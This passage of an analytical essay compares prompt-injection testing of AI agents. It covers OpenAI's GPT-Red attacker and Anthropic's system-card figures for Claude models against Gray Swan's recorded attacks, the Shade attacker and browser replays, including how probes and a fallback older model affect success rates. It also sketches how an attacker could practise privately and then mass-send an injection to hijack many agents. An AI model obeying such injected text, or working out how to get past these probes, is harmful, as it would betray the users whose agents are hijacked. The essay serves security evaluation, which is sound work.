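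They did not run these tests on GPT-5.6, whose results on unseen tasks give some reason to think it learned more than a list of attacks. Still, it resisted GPT-Red's direct injections almost perfectly but some of the harder indirect attacks only about half the time. The tests differ in too many ways to attribute this gap to familiarity alone. OpenAI could investigate this by applying the same classifiers to its models before and after training with GPT-Red.

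### Adding real attacks to the search

In addition to using search, OpenAI says it looks for attacks on its products around the world, feeds the techniques it observes into the same process and emulates them. It then uses what it learns to improve the model and the protections around it, such as monitoring and the safety instructions the model receives. The company hasn't published how many real attacks it has found or how much they influence training.

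In the invented example with four strategies, this would let a tester add Strategy D as soon as the first attacker used it. Optimization could then find the most effective versions of D before other attackers did. *GPT-Red* reports that its trained attacker follows examples and general guidance well, so testers could presumably direct it towards a newly observed technique without retraining. They would still need to notice the first attack, which may be hard when a successful injection also makes the agent hide what it did.

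Records alone would be too narrow for training on this scale. The same paper argues that collections of attacks from human testers and real incidents are small, and that a model trained on them soon learns their particular patterns but remains vulnerable to an attacker who adapts. GPT-Red can produce far more attacks, but they don't show how often criminals will use each one. The observed attacks could supply some of that information if OpenAI tracks how common each technique is as well as adding it to the list.

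## Replayed and adaptive attacks in Anthropic's system cards

In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 resisted every recorded human attack, but some of GPT-Red's harder attacks worked up to half the time. Anthropic publishes a similar comparison for its Claude models, along with the number of tries and the effect of its safeguards. The figures appear in system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and safety tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 came out in July, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 came out in September.

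### Where the attacks come from

One benchmark uses attacks that people wrote in Gray Swan's public competitions, which continue the contest with 13 targets. For the September version, Gray Swan removed duplicates and selected 1,804 attacks that had worked on many models. They cover 37 scenarios in which an agent writes code, uses tools or operates a computer through its screen. The attack set is static, and Anthropic reports the chance that at least one attack succeeds in one, ten or 15 tries.

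Anthropic leaves out models that the competitors attacked directly. These models usually do worse because the competitors often tailored their attacks to them. Leaving them out makes the ranking fairer, but the benchmark then measures only how well attacks written for other models carry over.

For coding agents, Anthropic uses Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that combines search, reinforcement learning and ideas from people. Gray Swan trains Shade on 40 scenarios against earlier Claude models, then runs it against the latest models on the same scenarios, with 200 attempts per scenario. Anthropic describes this as a test against attackers who refine their attacks, but Gray Swan does not retrain Shade against the latest models, so the test is less demanding than the one the improved KataGo failed. Shade is also used against agents that operate a computer, in 14 scenarios with 200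 attempts each.

The browser test has 110 scenarios with ten attempts each. In July, Anthropic called an earlier version of this test adaptive. The September card explains that the attacks came from testing against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and that Anthropic then applied them to newer models. By that description, the attacks are static, although they were originally refined against a live target.

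The September card has no results for Opus 5 or Fable 5.1 from a live bug bounty, in which people attack the newest model directly and can revise their attacks. Anthropic's June card for Claude Sonnet 5 has a section on such a bounty, and in July Anthropic was still setting one up for Opus 5. The gap is serious because people as a group beat every challenge in the 2025 competition.

### Results for two models

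The table gives the September results for both models with step-by-step reasoning turned on. Rows marked "each" show the attack success rate per attempt, and the other rows show how often at least one attempt succeeded. The added safeguards in the coding and computer tests are probes, which inspect what the agent reads and flag text that looks like an injection. The browser test instead uses "auto mode", which combines the probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions.

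| Test | Tries | Fable 5.1, no added safeguards | Fable 5.1, safeguards | Opus 5, no added safeguards | Opus 5, safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded human attacks | 1 | 0.1% | – | 0.4% | – |
| Recorded human attacks | 15 | 1.0% | – | 4.8% | – |
| Coding, older Shade | each | 9.26% | 2.05% | 2.68% | 0.39% |
| Coding, older Shade | 200 | 31 of 40 | 18 of 40 | 27 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger Shade | each | 56.87% | 12.80% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
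| Coding, stronger Shade | 200 | 38 of 40 | 36 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Computer use, Shade | each | 0.07% | 0.07% | 0.18% | 0.18% |
| Computer use, Shade | 200 | 2 of 14 | 2 of 14 | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Browser, replayed attacks | each | 2.64% | 0% | 2.09% | 0% |
| Browser, replayed attacks | 10 | 10 of 110 | 0 of 110 | 7 of 110 | 0 of 110 |

Citing the study by Nasr and colleagues, Anthropic warns in both cards that fixed datasets can create "a false sense of security", because a model may resist established attack patterns and still be vulnerable to new ones. Fixed datasets also stop being informative once models learn to resist them. Anthropic retired an earlier benchmark because Claude models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases.

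The coding results for Opus 5 fit the warning well. A single recorded attack succeeded 0.4% of the time, compared with 91% for a single attempt by the stronger version of Shade. The computer-use results do not fit it, since Shade rarely succeeded there against either model.

### Tries, tasks and the strength of the attacker

More attempts could explain much of the difference in the share of scenarios broken, but not the gap between 0.4% and 91%, because those are both rates per attempt. If each recorded attack had an independent 0.4% chance of success against Opus 5, there would be about a 55% chance that at least one of 200 would succeed. The older Shade attacker broke 27 of 40 scenarios, or 68%, with the same number of attempts.

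That calculation probably overstates the effect of more attempts. At 0.4% per attempt, at least one of 15 independent attempts would succeed 5.8% of the time, but the benchmark figure is 4.8%. The older Shade attacker's successes were clustered much more in certain scenarios. At 2.68% per attempt, 200 independent attempts would have broken nearly every scenario, yet it never broke 13 of the 40.

The tasks also differ between the benchmark and the Shade tests, and Gray Swan's 40 scenarios may be harder to defend than the benchmark's coding scenarios. The benchmark's coding attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1 only 0.3% of the time when given 15 tries, so coding isn't a weak point in general.

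The two versions of Shade allow a better comparison because they attack the same scenarios with the same number of tries. Gray Swan trained the stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks. Against Claude Sonnet 5, a smaller model, it succeeded in 19.47% of attempts, compared with 0.3% for the older version, and broke 36 scenarios, compared with seven.

The improvement shows the effect of better attacker training, which is related to adaptation but not the same. Anthropic does not name the models each version was trained against, so the stronger version may have been trained against Sonnet 5 or Opus 5. Gray Swan could isolate the effect of adaptation by running Shade with and without feedback, as OpenAI did with its own attack model.

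On Opus 5, the probes cut the stronger attacker's success rate per attempt from 91% to 18%, but the attacker still broke all 40 scenarios. If the rate were the same in every scenario, the attacker would have needed five or six attempts on average instead of about one. That delay is useful if someone notices the failed attempts. The probes helped much less on Sonnet 5, where they cut the rate only from 19.47% to 15.76%, perhaps because the attacks that succeeded against this more resistant model were also harder for the probes to detect.

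Anthropic regards the stronger attacker as a stress test rather than a picture of the threat it expects, because the attacker trains on the same scenarios used in the test. Anthropic still plans to make it the main coding test, which is reasonable because the older version no longer finds many of the existing weaknesses.

### An older model behind the new one

Fable 5.1 seems far more vulnerable in the coding test than in the benchmark, but most of the coding answers did not come from Fable 5.1. When Anthropic's classifiers for requests related to hacking or biological weapons block a request to Fable 5.1, an older model, usually Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead.

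In the test with the older Shade attacker, Opus 4.8 handled 95% of the requests that received a valid answer, and 9.77% of the attacks against it succeeded. Fable 5.1 answered the other 369 requests itself, and none of those attacks succeeded. With the stronger attacker, Opus 4.8 answered about 64% of requests, and Fable 5.1 handled 2,826 itself. All the successful attacks were against Opus 4.8, which implies that about 89% of the attacks that reached it worked.

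If those 2,826 attempts were independent, one could be 95% confident that the true success rate was below about 0.11%. But the classifier did not divide the requests at random. It may have sent the most dangerous attacks to Opus 4.8 and left the weaker ones for Fable 5.1. The attacker may also have practised on Opus 4.8, in which case some of its failures against Fable 5.1 would resemble the KataGo attacker's low win rates against other Go programs.

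The 56.87% is therefore weak evidence of how well Fable 5.1 was trained. It still matters to users judging the product's safety, because either model may answer them. A classifier meant to prevent one kind of misuse passed the work to a model that was easier to hijack. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

The same change makes it risky to compare the two cards. In July, the older Shade attacker succeeded in 0.56% of attempts against Opus 5 and in 13 of 40 scenarios. In September, it succeeded in 2.68% of attempts and in 27 scenarios. The September tests were the first to include the switch to an older model, Opus 4.8, which handled 57% of the valid requests sent to Opus 5. The switch is more than enough to explain the increase, so the increase doesn't show that Opus 5 became less resistant.

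Switching models made almost no difference on the benchmark of recorded attacks. Opus 4.8 answered 23% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1. Attacks succeeded in one of those 1,653 requests, compared with four of the 5,471 that Fable 5.1 answered. Under the stronger search, however, attacks on Opus 4.8 nearly always worked, a weakness that the recorded attacks did not reveal.

### Where the recorded attacks did better

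In computer use, the recorded human attacks succeeded more often than the adaptive ones. Given 15 tries, the recorded attacks succeeded at least once against Fable 5.1 in 4.1% of cases, or about 0.28% per try if the tries were independent. Shade, the adaptive attacker, succeeded in two of 2,800 attempts, or 0.07%. The fourfold difference is only a rough guide, because the scenarios differ and Shade succeeded only twice, but it shows that adaptive attacks are not necessarily stronger.

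One likely reason is that Gray Swan has put more work into attacking coding agents. The September card describes the stronger version of Shade only for coding. If Gray Swan trained a similar attacker for computer use, the 0.07% rate might rise as sharply as the rate against Sonnet 5 did.

In February 2026, attacks had succeeded less often in coding than in computer use, the reverse of the September result. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the agent operated a computer with step-by-step reasoning turned on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate had reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. A company that chose coding as the safer use because of the February result would have had to reconsider in September.

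### Newer records and older ones

Recorded attacks can be a hard test when they are recent. In July, Anthropic published results from 1,130 attacks across 28 new scenarios. These attacks were newer than those that had failed against GPT-5.6 in OpenAI's test. Against Sol, the most capable version of GPT-5.6, a single attack succeeded 3.1% of the time, and at least one of 15 attacks succeeded 20.0% of the time.

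The tests differ in more than the age of the attacks. Gray Swan selected attacks that had worked on many models and tested GPT-5.6 as outsiders can use it. Still, a developer who relied on the older attacks would have missed weaknesses that people could exploit with texts written for other models.

Opus 5 also did worse after Gray Swan added nine scenarios and 670 newer attacks. The attack success rate within 15 tries rose from 2.0% in July to 4.8% in September. The September figure includes answers from the older model, but this had little effect on the Fable models' results in the same test, so the new attacks are the more likely cause. A red-team policy that imitates people needs fresh records, much as Piet and colleagues' jailbreak detector needed weekly retraining.

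In the browser test, none of the 1,100 attempts against Fable 5.1 worked with auto mode on. Anthropic had developed the attacks against Opus 4.7, and does not report letting the attackers revise them against auto mode. The replayed attacks therefore can't show how well auto mode would hold up under adaptive attack. It may do better than the defences that Nasr and colleagues tested, because an attack has to get past the probes and then past a separate check on the agent's actions.

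Without auto mode, 29 attempts succeeded in ten scenarios, 21 of them against an older model that had taken over from Fable 5.1. Anthropic checked these cases by hand and judged them all low severity.

### What an attacker outside the test could do

Anthropic says Shade has an easier task than a real attacker because it knows the scenario in advance and can try 200 times without risking detection. A real attacker who plants text on a web page usually doesn't know what the user will ask, which tools the agent has or whether the attack worked.

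But real attackers can also make many attempts by targeting many victims. Anthropic gives the example of one malicious email sent to a thousand inboxes. At the benchmark rate of 0.4% per try, an average attack sent to a thousand users of Opus 5 would hijack about four agents, even if the sender got no feedback and never adapted the attack.

An attacker can also practise in private. Suppose one attack text in 100 works 40% of the time and the other 99 never work, which gives the same average of 0.4%. An attacker who opens an account and tries a new text each time will need about 250 tries to get a first success. Sending the successful text to a thousand users would then hijack about 400 agents instead of four. No victim would see the failed attempts, although Anthropic might notice them and ban the account. The practice would also be less useful if the victims' agents had different tools or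 instructions.

The benchmark's single-attempt result therefore best represents someone who copies a published attack and sends it out widely, though Gray Swan chose unusually effective attacks. Shade is closer to an attacker who has studied a particular company's coding agent and can keep trying.

The browser test probably comes closest to simulating an attacker who practises first. Its attacks were refined on one model and then used unchanged on another, in the same software that customers use. To make the test more realistic, Anthropic could let the attackers practise on the current product with auto mode on, as any customer can, before finalising the attack texts.

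The weight each result deserves depends on how common these kinds of attacker are. Anthropic's probes inspect what agents read in many of its products, so the company is well placed to count real injections and sort them by aim and sophistication. Neither card includes such a count in its prompt-injection results. The count would miss injections that the probes fail to recognize, but it would still be better evidence of the mix of attacks that agents face than the entries in a prize competition.
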